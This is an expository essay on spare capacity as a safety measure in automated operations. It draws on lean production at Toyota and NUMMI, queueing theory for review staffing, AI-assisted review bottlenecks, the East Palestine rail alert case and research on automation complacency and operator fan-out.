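# Spare capacity as a safety measure in automated operations

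## What spare capacity is, and why it is called waste

Spare capacity, or slack, is people's time or machine capability that ordinary work does not use and that an operation can redirect to a disturbance in time to matter. Hospitals, factories, airlines and data centres have always carried some. Automation changes who holds it. Once software does the routine part of a job, fewer people remain, and much of their work is irregular: they notice when the software has gone wrong, overrule it, or take over when it stops. Between these events they have little to show for their time, so a manager looking for savings will quickly see it as waste, and is sometimes right.

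### One pharmacist at a counter

Suppose a single pharmacist checks prescriptions. Each check takes four minutes, and a new prescription arrives every five. Four minutes is the service time, meaning the time one case occupies a person or machine, not counting waiting. The pharmacist works 48 minutes of each hour and has 12 left over, so utilisation, the share of available capacity in use, is 80%.

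Then a dose looks too high, and the pharmacist spends ten minutes on the phone to the doctor. Two prescriptions arrive during the call and form a backlog, which is work that has arrived but has not yet been done. The pharmacist can clear it only by gaining one minute on each new arrival, so the next nine customers all have to wait. The first waits nine minutes, and each one after that waits a minute less. The pharmacist is back on schedule about 45 minutes after the call began.

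The hour had twelve spare minutes, more than the ten needed to call the doctor, but they came one at a time and so couldn't be used for the call. The definition includes "in time to matter" because a utilisation figure shows how much time was unused, but not whether anyone could have used it.

Redundancy, unlike spare capacity, means having a duplicate component that takes over when the original fails. A second label printer is redundant, but it doesn't help with the phone call. Duplicates can also lack the spare capacity to cover for each other. If two pharmacists are each busy 80% of the time and one goes home ill, the other is left with 160% of the work one person can do.

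Spare capacity also differs from inventory. *The lenses of lean*, by the operations management scholars Hopp and Spearman, starts from the principle that an operation has to absorb variability, defined as any deviation from absolute regularity, with some mixture of inventory, capacity and time. At the pharmacy counter, inventory would be boxes of common medicines packed the night before, capacity the pharmacist's free minutes, and time the customers' waiting. Inventory only helps with work that someone can do in advance, and a pharmacist can't prepare the answer to a question about a dose that no doctor has yet prescribed. For most safety work the choice is therefore between capacity and waiting, and only capacity is suitable where waiting is dangerous.

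### What the spare hours are for

To notice an anomaly, someone needs enough free attention to look at something the current task does not require, such as a pump that sounds wrong or a run of approvals that are all for the same amount. An operator racing through a queue of cases is present but has no attention left for a case that is odd in a way the form does not cover.

Questioning an automated decision takes time and the authority to use it. A claims reviewer who doubts a refusal that the software recommends may need twenty minutes with the file, and needs permission to hold the case and overrule the recommendation. A reviewer with a target of thirty files an hour has an average of two minutes for each, which is too little time to use that authority in practice.

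Recovering from a failure takes machine capacity and people. The machines still running must handle the load of the failed ones as well as the backlog that built up in the meantime. People must do whatever the machines cannot, which can be a great deal at once, as when robotaxis stopped around San Francisco during a power cut.

*On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Allspaw, Long and Cook, 2021) describes how one software company kept spare hands for serious outages. A group of initially eight experienced engineers took turns to stand by. Each was on call about one week in eight and planned work for that week that was easy to interrupt. The engineer was still working, but the week counted as spare capacity because they could drop that work. The company treated the lost output as overhead. Some incidents ended sooner, and the other senior engineers could stay at their own work, where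 previously a bad outage had pulled in many of them. The paper is a case study by researchers who worked alongside the company, and it gives no figures for how much sooner incidents ended, so it is better evidence that the arrangement is workable than of how large its effect is.

The resources do not substitute for one another. Having extra servers, for example, does not help anyone notice a problem. An operation can also lose several of these resources without anyone deciding to give them up. Rayo and Saurin (2019), in *Making Room for Slack*, report that this happened in a 2013 mishap on the International Space Station: early design decisions had unintentionally removed the ability to recognise that something needed to change, to coordinate a response, and to respond in time.

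### Slack by design and slack by luck

Tarcisio Saurin, an industrial engineer at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, has tried to put these different resources into one classification. In *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack* (2017), he argues that managers who work to cut waste think of slack as time and stock, and so overlook much of what a complex operation uses to cope with surprises. One overlooked kind is conceptual slack, which means having several perspectives on the same situation, as when a nurse and a pharmacist read the same order differently.

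Slack can also be classified by whether it was designed in, like a relief shift, or is opportunistic, like a colleague from a quiet ward who happens to be free and to know the equipment. *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems* (Saurin and Werle, 2017) sets out an eleven-step method that covers both kinds, including slack that arises when staff organise themselves, and applies it in a hospital maternity ward. The method puts different kinds of slack on a common measure, then ranks sources of variability by how well the slack covers them. This ranking is probably its most practical feature, because it can show that slack is plentiful in one place but missing where the variability arises. Opportunistic slack is vulnerable because it appears in no budget, so a reorganisation can remove it without changing the accounts.

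Designed-in slack has the opposite trouble, which is that everybody can see it. Rayo and Saurin expect a fixed reserve to look like waste and other projects to absorb it bit by bit. They prefer systems that borrow resources when the need arises, which cost more to design and less to run. (The on-call engineers above are close to this.)

Adding slack does not automatically make a system safer, because it affects the rest of the system. When members left the on-call group that Allspaw, Long and Cook describe, those who stayed were on call more often. Their home teams had the same workload but less of their time, so the reserve for outages reduced the capacity for ordinary development. Adding a second reviewer can similarly weaken the first review if the first reviewer starts to rely on the second to catch mistakes. A stock of parts between two machines protects the second machine from a breakdown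 of the first, but it also hides the first machine's errors. The most influential argument against slack is based on this last effect.

### The lean case

In the late 1980s, researchers gave the name "lean production" to a set of methods derived mainly from Toyota's factories. The usual lean list of seven wastes includes both waiting and inventory. The reasoning behind the list is better than its critics sometimes acknowledge.

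Spare capacity is called waste partly for financial reasons. In an internal handbook, Toyota (1973) warned that a firm cannot recover the money it spends on plant and machinery, even if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary, and that firms which over-invest can look healthy in a boom and collapse in a downturn. It also argued that a machine that does 0.9 of a person's work saves no wages, because the remaining 0.1, often just watching the machine, still needs a person. Toyota's remedy was to build machines that detect an abnormality and stop by themselves. In its current account of the system, Toyota still gives this as a reason why nobody needs to stand over the equipment. The remedy works for faults that a sensor can recognise, but it helps less with faults that nobody foresaw when choosing the sensors.

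The other part is about quality. Suppose a drilling machine feeds an assembly station through a stock of 200 good parts (again an illustrative figure), and the drill slips off centre. The station goes on using the good parts. By the time a bad one reaches it, the drill has made 200 more, and the cause of the slip may have left no trace. With a stock of two parts, the station stops almost at once and someone goes to look at the drill. Cutting the buffer makes the fault visible while it is small and its cause is recent. Flinchbaugh's MIT thesis on the design of a lean factory reaches a compatible conclusion by modelling. Larger buffers and faster upstream machines raised output but required investment, while reducing variation through better problem solving gave the same benefit without it.

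*Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996) compares a California car plant under two managements, and the comparison favours the lean side. General Motors closed the plant in 1982, and it reopened in 1984 as a joint venture under Toyota's management, with largely the same workforce and comparable equipment. Under General Motors, the standard tasks kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds of a 60-second cycle, and 35 was not unusual in practice. Under Toyota the norm was nearer 57. One worker recalled that the old plant had also kept 20% more people than it should have needed, to cover absences. By any simple count the old plant had far more slack, but its quality was poor. By 1986 the new plant had almost doubled the productivity of the old one's best years and was building some of the best-made cars in the industry. Too much else changed (labour relations, training, the design of the cars)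 for this to show that idle seconds do harm, but it does show that a plant can have many of them and get very little safety or quality in return.

### Who answers the cord

Toyota's own assembly line is evidence against the lean case. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on an overhead board, the andon, and calls the supervisor or team leader. Toyota explained in an April 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), that the line keeps running to the next fixed position, the end of one complete job, which gives the supervisor time to solve the problem. If they solve it within the cycle, the line does not stop.

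The arrangement depends on somebody arriving within about a minute, so that person cannot be busy building cars. Team leaders "do not have a fixed production job", according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's glossary entry *Team Leader*. In the institute's *Team Leaders*, Jamie Bonini, who heads the Toyota affiliate that teaches the system to other organisations, says there is usually one leader for every four workers, sometimes for every six. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), Takehiko Harada warned in a book on the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno against giving leaders routine production work just because no lamp is flashing, and wanted them to spend quiet periods on the causes of earlier calls.

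Adler's figures allow a rough calculation of what this amounts to. NUMMI expected team leaders to work on the line some 40% of the time, filling in for absent colleagues. Take six workers and their leader over one 60-second cycle:

| | Six workers' unused seconds | Leader's seconds off the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plant, standard task times | 90 | not known | at least 90 |
| NUMMI | 18 | 36 | 54 |

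NUMMI had less slack in total, but two thirds of it, 36 seconds, belonged to the team leader, who knew every job in the team and could walk to the problem. The old plant's 90 seconds were split into fifteen-second pieces, one per worker, like the pharmacist's spare minutes. NUMMI's leaders used their time to train newcomers and work on improvements, but they could break off when a problem came up.

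Read this way, lean practice at Toyota removed spare capacity from individual workstations and from the stock between them, but kept it in the people who respond to problems. The 1973 handbook has a heading to the effect that spare capacity allows practice, meaning that workers with no useful production to do should rehearse changing over the machines. NUMMI followed a similar policy in 1987 and 1988, when the plant ran at under 60% of capacity. It laid nobody off and used the time for training, improvement projects and maintenance that contractors had done before.

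It is harder to say how much of Toyota's performance is due to the free team leader. Most descriptions of the role come from people who teach it, and no study in this literature has varied only the leader's free time. Adler also cites a survey that weakens a strong claim. In 1993, American-owned plants had only 6% of their workers in teams, compared with 76% in Japanese-owned plants in the United States, but they had only slightly more defects, at 61 per 100 vehicles compared with 56. A free leader is also not sufficient. Ford's Dearborn truck plant had team leaders and an andon system, but in 2007 its workers pulled the cord about twice a week, compared with about 2,000 times at Toyota's Kentucky plant, according to a BBC report relayed by Lean Blog. The number of pulls depends on workers' willingness to call as well as the number of faults, and workers who expect no help, or expect blame,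 stop calling.

The evidence does support the view that this kind of slack disappears easily, even in the industry that understands it best. At NUMMI, group leaders under pressure for output sometimes pulled the cord again at once to restart the line, and put off the underlying problem. For *Group leaders and teamwork in the over-lean production system* (2014), Inamizu, Fukuzawa and colleagues spent five months in a Japanese car plant and filmed its group leaders, the managers one level above the team leaders. Many group leaders were doing tasks on the line. The plant was highly productive and got through a difficult period that way, but the researchers judged that it coped badly with changes in the team and that staying "over-lean" would weaken it in the long run. In other settings the harm can come much faster, as in German hospitals, where deaths rose sharply once occupancy passed a tipping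 point.

Saurin's criticism that lean has no solid theory of slack therefore seems fair, even though Toyota, its best-known practitioner, knew from experience which unused hours to protect. A firm that copies the drive against waste without that experience has only a utilisation report to go on, and there the old plant's scattered seconds and the team leader's free minutes look alike. Someone who has to cut, keep or add capacity in an automated operation needs a way to tell which unused time makes the operation safer.

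## How delay grows as an operation fills up

Unused time makes an operation safer when it shortens the wait for someone who can deal with a problem. The reduction depends on how full the operation already is, but is far from proportional to it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate the reduction from a few quantities that most operations can measure.

### Measuring the load

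The load on an operation is its arrival rate multiplied by its service time. If eight cases an hour arrive for review and each takes six minutes, they bring 48 minutes of work an hour, which is a load of 0.8. The load is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy without a break. Dividing it by the capacity, here the number of reviewers available, gives the utilisation, so one reviewer would be 80% busy and two reviewers 40%.

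All the inputs are easy to get wrong. Service time has to include all the reviewer's work on a case, such as the phone call, the notes and any correction weeks later. Capacity includes only the hours when a reviewer could take a case, so someone who spends two hours of an eight-hour shift in meetings and on breaks counts as three quarters of a reviewer. The arrival rate has to come from a count of arrivals, not from records of how busy people were. Nobody can work more than 60 minutes in an hour, so a timesheet shows 100% whether the load on one reviewer is 1.0 or 1.3.

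A daily average hides the busy hours when delays build up. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten cases an hour and receives six an hour for most of an eight-hour shift, but 13 an hour during a two-hour rush (illustrative figures). The day's total is 62 cases against a capacity of 80, so utilisation is 78%, which looks comfortable. During the rush, however, 26 cases arrive and the reviewer finishes only 20. Even if cases arrive at regular intervals, the backlog reaches six cases, or 36 minutes of work, by the end of the rush and takes another hour and a half to clear. Because 42% of the day's cases arrive during the rush, which is only a quarter of the shift, the daily average also understates how busy the reviewer is, on average, when a case arrives.

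The average arrival rate changes over time in nearly all practical applications, according to *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020), and a calculation based on the long-run average essentially ignores this. In *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System*, Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006) review ways to adapt standard queueing theory, which describes steady conditions, to demand that varies predictably over the day. When cases take little time to handle, the simplest way is to calculate the load separately for each hour or half hour.

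Measuring load takes more care when cases are long, because people may still be working on earlier arrivals. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) therefore defines the load at a given moment as the average number of agents who would be busy if there were always enough of them. If an investigation takes three hours, the load peaks well after the arrivals do, and a manager who sets staffing by the arrival count will send people home too early.

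### Why the last few per cent cost so much

Take a single reviewer who handles cases in order of arrival, with cases coming in at random around a steady average rate. The average wait before a review starts is

wait = [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × service time

Here u is the utilisation and c² measures how variable the service times are, where c is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The value of c² is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation equals the mean. Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchin worked out the formula in the early 1930s.

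A short derivation explains its shape. A new case finds the reviewer busy with probability u, and must then wait for the current case to finish. It must also wait for the cases already in the queue. Their average number is the arrival rate times the average wait, and each takes one service time, so together they represent u × wait of work. The average wait therefore appears on both sides of the equation:

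wait = average time left on the current case + u × wait

Solving for the wait means dividing by 1 − u, the unused share of the reviewer's time, so the wait grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

The factor (1 + c²)/2 comes from the time left on the current case. If every review takes exactly six minutes, a new case that finds the reviewer busy arrives, on average, halfway through a review, with three minutes left. If reviews vary in length, the new case is more likely to arrive during a long one, because long reviews take up more of the day. The average time left is then more than three minutes, and at c² = 1 it is six. The wait is also proportional to the last factor, service time, so if every review takes twice as long at the same utilisation, every wait doubles.

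For a six-minute review the formula gives these average waits:

| Utilisation | Cases per hour | Unused minutes per hour | Average wait if c² = 0 | Average wait if c² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 18 | 7 min | 14 min |
| 80% | 8 | 12 | 12 min | 24 min |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | 27 min | 54 min |
| 95% | 9.5 | 3 | 57 min | 114 min |

With c² = 1, raising utilization from 70% to 80% lets the operation handle one more case an hour and adds ten minutes to the wait. Raising it from 90% to 95% fills three of the six unused minutes in each hour. The operation then handles one more case every two hours, but every case waits an hour longer, which doubles the delay.

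A c² of 1 is a reasonable starting point where nobody has measured it. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites research on call centres in which the standard deviation of service times was close to the mean. Review work can be more variable than that, particularly if software has already dealt with the ordinary cases. Suppose nine reviews in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 33. The mean is still six minutes, but c² is 2.25, and the average wait at 80% utilisation is 39 minutes instead of 24. Cutting the long reviews short would reduce the wait, but those may be the ones in which reviewers find problems.

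The average wait also doesn't show how long the worst waits are. The exponential distribution is a common pattern, with c² = 1, in which short reviews are frequent and long ones are rare. If review times follow it, then at 90% utilisation one case in ten starts at once and about one in eight waits more than two hours. Where waiting is dangerous, limiting the share of long waits is more useful than limiting the average wait.

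Irregular arrivals also lengthen waits. The pharmacist had no queue before the phone call only because prescriptions came at even intervals. If they had arrived at random at the same rate, the average wait would have been eight minutes even without the call. In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published a more general formula, which replaces the 1 in (1 + c²)/2 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. This measure is 0 for a fixed timetable, 1 for random arrivals and higher for bursts. The formula is an approximation and works best when utilisation is high. If the measure is 4, the 24-minute wait at 80% utilisation becomes an hour.

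These are long-run averages. At 95% utilisation, waits can take many shifts to build up to the average of 114 minutes, so a reviewer who starts each morning with nothing waiting will see shorter delays. If a backlog carries over from one day to the next, delays can keep building towards that average.

### Why a large team can run fuller

When reviewers have separate queues, one can sit idle while cases wait for another. A shared queue prevents this, as van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) explain in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, a tutorial on large service systems. If 110 reviewers handle six-minute cases and are each busy 91% of the time, the average wait is an hour with separate queues and about nine seconds with a shared one.

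The reason is that random ups and downs partly cancel. Imagine an operation with so many reviewers that no case ever waits. The number who are busy will fluctuate around the load, and if cases arrive independently of one another, its standard deviation is the square root of the load. With a load of 4, the number is mostly between 2 and 6, a swing of half the load either way. With a load of 100, it is mostly between 90 and 110, a swing of only a tenth. An operation needs enough people for the load and a margin for the swing, which gives the square-root staffing rule:

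staff = load + b√load

The number b sets how cautious the margin is. With b = 1, a load of 4 needs 4 + 2 = 6 people, who are 67% busy, and a load of 100 needs 100 + 10 = 110 people, who are 91% busy. The standard formulas in the tutorial, again with random arrivals and exponentially distributed six-minute reviews, show how such teams perform:

| Team | Load | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait over all cases |
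|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.91 | 91% | 91% | 60 min |
| 6 people | 4 | 67% | 28% | 51 seconds |
| 6 people | 5.45 | 91% | 76% | 8 min |
| 110 people | 100 | 91% | 24% | 9 seconds |

No single utilisation target suits all of these teams. If a company sets 91% everywhere because its largest centre manages well at that level, the average wait in a six-person team rises from under a minute to more than eight minutes. If it sets 67% everywhere, the large centre needs 150 people for work that 110 can do with hardly any waiting. A benchmark from another organisation is therefore of little use unless the size of the team it came from is known.

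The choice of b depends on the consequences of waiting. *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* derives b from the ratio of the hourly cost of a customer's delay to the hourly cost of an agent, and reports that the resulting staffing levels were optimal or within one agent of optimal for teams from very small to extremely large. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which deals with customers who return for further service, describes this kind of approximation as accurate even for small systems. In safety work, the expected harm from delay is hard to price, so it may be easier to decide what share of cases may wait at all. For the team with a load of 4, raising b to 2 increases staffing from six people to eight and cuts the share of cases that wait from 28% to 6%.

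The head count in the rule includes only people who can take any case in the queue. If six of a centre's 110 reviewers are qualified to judge alarms from a chemical plant, the head count for those alarms is six. If the same six also take ordinary cases, they may all be busy when an alarm arrives, so the centre has to keep some of their time free or let them interrupt other cases.

### When cases do not arrive independently

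Both the waiting formula and the square-root rule assume that cases arrive independently, so one arrival doesn't change the chance of another. The assumption is least safe for large teams, because their margin is small relative to their load. If 10% more work arrives than forecast, the six-person team goes from 67% to 73% busy, while the 110-person team goes from 91% to 100% and its backlog tends to grow until the extra work stops.

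Real arrivals often vary more than they would if they were independent. Hong and colleagues counted calls to New York City's 311 line, which handles non-emergency requests, in ten-minute periods over 96 weekdays in 2017. If the calls had been independent, the variance of each count would have equalled its mean. The variance was much larger, especially between 09:00 and 16:00, when the line was busiest. It also grew faster than the mean, roughly as the mean to the power of 1.21. The safety margin then has to grow as the load to the power of about 0.6, instead of 0.5 as in the square-root rule. When the load rises from 4 to 100, the margin must grow about sevenfold instead of fivefold.

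They also tested staffing rules in a simulation with a load of 400 and a target that 5% of cases should wait. The square-root rule gave a staff of 433, and their refined rule gave 532. They generated the arrivals from their own model, with stronger clustering than they had found in New York, so the gap of 99 people shows the direction of the square-root rule's error more reliably than its size.

An operation can check whether its cases arrive independently by counting arrivals in the same hour on many ordinary weekdays. If they do, and the average is 100, almost all the counts should fall between 80 and 120. Frequent counts of 70 or 140 mean that a shared cause, such as the weather or a deadline, is affecting many cases together, and that the square-root margin is too small. The square-root rule fails altogether in a surge, when a single fault can send in hundreds of cases at once.

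### Faster tasks and longer waits

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change both the average service time and its variability, and the two changes can have opposite effects on the wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team as a single server that can either do each task by hand or review an AI draft. Drafting takes none of the team's time and reviewing takes a little, but some errors escape review and later require long rework.

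In their main example, a task takes 1.00 hour on average by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on every draft. In 85% of cases that is the end of it, but in 15% an error escapes, and correcting it takes more than two hours on average. The mean is now 0.85 hours, an apparent saving of 15%, but c² is 1.25. Putting both sets of figures into the waiting formula gives:

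| Tasks arriving per hour | Utilisation by hand | Average wait by hand | Utilisation with AI | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 33 min | 43% | 42 min |
| 0.76 | 76% | 1.75 hours | 65% | 1.75 hours |
| 0.90 | 90% | 4.95 hours | 77% | 3.1 hours |

At half load, the team with AI has more unused time than the manual team but longer waits. A manager who looked only at utilisation or time per task would see an improvement. Waits are equal at an arrival rate of about 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that rate, AI shortens the wait despite the rework, because the manual team is near saturation and any cut in the average workload greatly reduces delay. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the manual team's backlog would grow indefinitely, but it stabilises if AI handles at least 61% of the tasks. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the backlog keeps growing whatever share AI handles.

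The result depends on the total human time a task takes, including review and expected rework, rather than on how quickly the draft is produced. It is therefore sensitive to where people stop measuring. If customers or another department have to deal with the errors that review misses, the team will record a mean time per task well below 0.85 hours, with very little variation, and AI will look better than it is for the organisation as a whole.

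The effect is modest in this example, however. The formula covers only the wait before work begins. Adding the work itself, a task at half load takes 1.55 hours from start to finish by hand and 1.56 with AI, which is no difference in practice. The model also treats the review and any later rework as one continuous job. If errors came back much later, as separate jobs at random times, a rough calculation with the same formula puts the break-even point nearer 0.5 than 0.76, so AI would lengthen waits over a narrower range. On the other hand, bursts of arrivals would make the waits longer, and so would a heavier tail of rework. The authors chose the figures to illustrate the mechanism, and the paper contains no field data. It establishes that a lower average time per task does not guarantee a shorter queue, but it cannot say how often AI has lengthened one. (The model also predicts that reviewers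 check less as the load rises.)

There is field evidence for part of this account. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company that had set out to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

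This fits a review bottleneck better than it fits the rework mechanism. AI-authored changes went through no more rounds of revision than others, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although these measures can miss defects that surface slowly. The comparison is correlational, and the AI-authored changes may have been harder in ways the data do not record. The 20% also includes time after a reviewer first responded, whereas the formula describes the wait before work starts. The company also relied increasingly on automated review, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The reviewers' load would have grown even more if people had kept checking the same proportion of changes.

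## Spare attention for noticing that something is wrong

The waiting formula covers only the time after a case joins a queue. The time it takes someone to notice a fault adds to that wait. Spare capacity can shorten this time too, but the effect is less straightforward because whoever is monitoring needs both free time and attention, and neither guarantees the other.

### One analyst and three louder alerts

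On 3 February 2023 a wheel bearing overheated on a Norfolk Southern freight train in Ohio, and 38 cars derailed at East Palestine. Eleven of them were tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire and an evacuation followed. Railways use trackside detectors to measure the heat of passing bearings. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024), the bearing that failed was 38°F above the air temperature at Sebring at 7:47 pm, 103°F above at Salem at 8:13 and 253°F above at East Palestine at 8:52, two minutes before the train derailed.

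Norfolk Southern's system had two kinds of alert. A reading more than 200°F above the air temperature triggered an absolute alert, which went by radio to the train's crew and by electronic message to a company desk. A milder anomaly, such as the jump at Salem, triggered a non-critical alert, which went only to the desk. One analyst at a time staffed the desk, working from home on a 12-hour shift and watching alerts from the whole network. When the Salem alert came in, the analyst was dealing with three absolute alerts on other trains and did not notice it.

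The system was built to send those three alerts to the train crews as well. The Salem alert went only to the analyst, so it depended entirely on attention that the other three were using up. Norfolk Southern had no procedure for passing an alert to someone else if the analyst did not respond, and no time limit for acting on one. WYSU's *NTSB East Palestine hearings highlight Norfolk Southern's safety culture* (2023) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the desk was often understaffed. The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) reports that the analyst had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks and would rush to get his lunch and return to the screen.

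It is much less clear that a second analyst would have prevented the derailment. Under the company's rules for this type of alert, the analyst had to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but nobody was required to stop the train. The Federal Railroad Administration therefore concluded only that the staffing, like the procedures, may have contributed. The agency also tested the detector and found that it worked as intended. But according to Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024), NTSB staff called it faulty because a bearing that was already on fire should have set off an alarm. If the NTSB staff are right, a working detector could have warned the crew directly. The case is still good evidence that a busy watcher can overlook a quiet alert for 39 minutes.

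### Why a busy monitor misses failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the effect in the laboratory with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored a set of gauges and corrected most of the faults. The participants had to catch the faults the computer missed.

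*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail for a group of 24. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments. For some participants the computer always caught 14 of the 16, and for others it always caught nine. For a third set its performance alternated between good and poor from one block to the next. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the only sign of trouble was a pointer that had moved off centre. If the participant also missed the fault, it disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

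People whose computer's performance varied soon caught more than 80% of its misses. Those whose computer performed consistently, whether well or poorly, caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant in every block after the first. People with seven misses to find in each block did no better than people with two, so the rarity of failures cannot explain the result. The researchers' explanation is that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if its behaviour never changes.

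In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting anything. The participants who were used to a consistent computer improved but never did as well as the others, although both groups had been equally good at monitoring the gauges when they did all three tasks by hand.

The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was then "very efficient", and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability varied. Neither workload nor misplaced trust is therefore enough on its own to explain the misses. A person with two demanding tasks and a third that seems to need no attention will neglect the third, which is sensible only as long as the third keeps working. Freeing the person from the other tasks removed the problem, and giving them a visible reason to keep looking removed much of it.

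The participants were young and middle-aged nonprofessionals with ten minutes of practice, and their computer was far worse than anything an operator would install. Their inexperience matters less than one might expect, because complacency appears in experts as well as novices and simple practice does not overcome it, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

The second probably makes the experiment's results too optimistic. A computer that caught 14 faults in 16 left the participant 12 an hour to find. At the same rate of faults, one that caught 99% would leave about one an hour, and one that caught 99.9% about one in ten hours. The watcher could then finish a shift without seeing a miss, and would have no evidence that the machine ever makes one. The 1992 report predicted that complacency would limit performance even at a reliability of 99% or more, but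 its experiment did not test that.

### How many machines one person can watch

Engineers who design systems for supervising robots and drones use a measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can control. The basic formula is

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If, for illustration, a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can tend nine others in the meantime. The fan-out, or the number of machines one operator can handle, is then 10. In practice, fan-out has ranged from less than one, where one robot needs two or three operators, to between 12 and 16.

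The formula describes an operator who is always busy. That operator can just keep up with ten drones that need attention in strict rotation. If one drone needs two minutes, the next has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, included three sources of delay in a model of fan-out. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out what is going on, queue behind other vehicles, or wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and does not realise that the vehicle needs attention. Including these delays cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from the operator losing track. A two-thirds cut would leave the operator in the example with about three drones instead of ten.

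They also examined management by exception, in which the automation carries on unless the operator steps in. This should remove most queues, but the time vehicles spent waiting for the operator to notice a problem still cut capacity by 36%. This is probably the more important figure for a manager of automated work, because many automated operations run this way. An organisation that counts only the minutes people spend intervening will overestimate how many machines each person can watch. However, these are predictions from simulation, and the size of the cut will vary with the vehicles and the interface.

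### What a second operator changed

One remedy for an overstretched operator is to add a second and divide the machines between them. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tried this in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, with 48 paid participants in a simulated search for explosives. Sixteen worked alone and 32 in pairs. The easier condition had six robots that searched buildings for bombs, and the harder one added eight that swept the ground outside for mines. To measure spare attention, the researchers had a "commander" ask a question in a chat window every 12 or 13 seconds, among four or five irrelevant messages.

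In the harder condition, people working in pairs each answered 42% more questions than people working alone. They also rated mental activity 36% lower and time pressure 27% lower. In both conditions, each person in a pair controlled more than 35% fewer robots than a person working alone.

The number of mines found per person fell from 28 to 15.25, so a pair found 30.5 mines, only 2.5 more than one person alone. The researchers attribute this to "task diffusion", in which work becomes harder and less relevant the longer people do it. Most of the mines lay around the entrances to buildings, where participants knew to look. Once those were gone, the rest were scattered and hard to find, so a second person could add little. The pairs had not found all 65 mines, but they may well have run out of easy ones.

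A manager who judged the second operator only on the mine task would see almost no return on a doubled wage bill. The improvement was in the side questions, which did not count towards the participants' score. Similarly, most organisations record how many cases people close but not how many messages they miss.

The study has weaknesses. With about eight individuals and eight pairs in each condition, the 42% could easily have been much smaller or larger (p = 0.042). The pairs were friends or married couples, and they had a few more minutes of practice than the individuals. Answering a question that appears on the screen is also easier than noticing a fault that nobody has pointed out.

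Whetten and colleagues then simulated an operator who deliberately runs fewer robots than the maximum. They defined free capacity as one minus the ratio of robots in use to fan-out, so an operator who could manage ten robots and has five is 50% free. Total performance was highest at 50% free capacity. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for time spent coordinating.

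This result does not justify adopting 50% as a staffing rule. In the model, a robot's performance rises while the operator attends to it and falls afterwards. With the settings used, a fully loaded operator leaves a robot when its performance reaches a tenth of the maximum and returns when it has fallen to zero. Each robot therefore averages a twentieth of its maximum performance, so almost any extra attention looks valuable by comparison. The researchers warn that the best amount of spare capacity depends on the model's assumptions, and they left out errors and any losses from switching between robots. The mechanism is still plausible, because an operator with spare time can attend to a machine before it is in trouble.

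### The 70% rule

An often-quoted rule for supervisory work is that an operator's performance begins to suffer when they are busy more than 70% of the time. This is a reasonable warning sign, but there are good reasons to doubt that 70% is a limit.

Queueing theory has no threshold at 70%. If alerts arrive at random, a lone watcher who is busy 70% of the time will be occupied when seven in ten arrive. How much this matters depends on how long the tasks take. With c² = 1, the average wait is 14 minutes if each task takes six minutes, and 70 seconds if each takes 30 seconds. A 70-second delay may be fine for a warehouse robot stopped in an aisle, but not for a car stopped on a level crossing.

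Busy time is also hard to interpret, because people partly choose how busy to be. In an MIT thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) gave operators of simulated unmanned vehicles very little to do. Whatever the required load, they tended towards a similar level of activity, well above what the mission needed. If two operators both appear 70% busy, one may therefore be able to drop much of that work when something happens, while the other may have only tasks that cannot wait.

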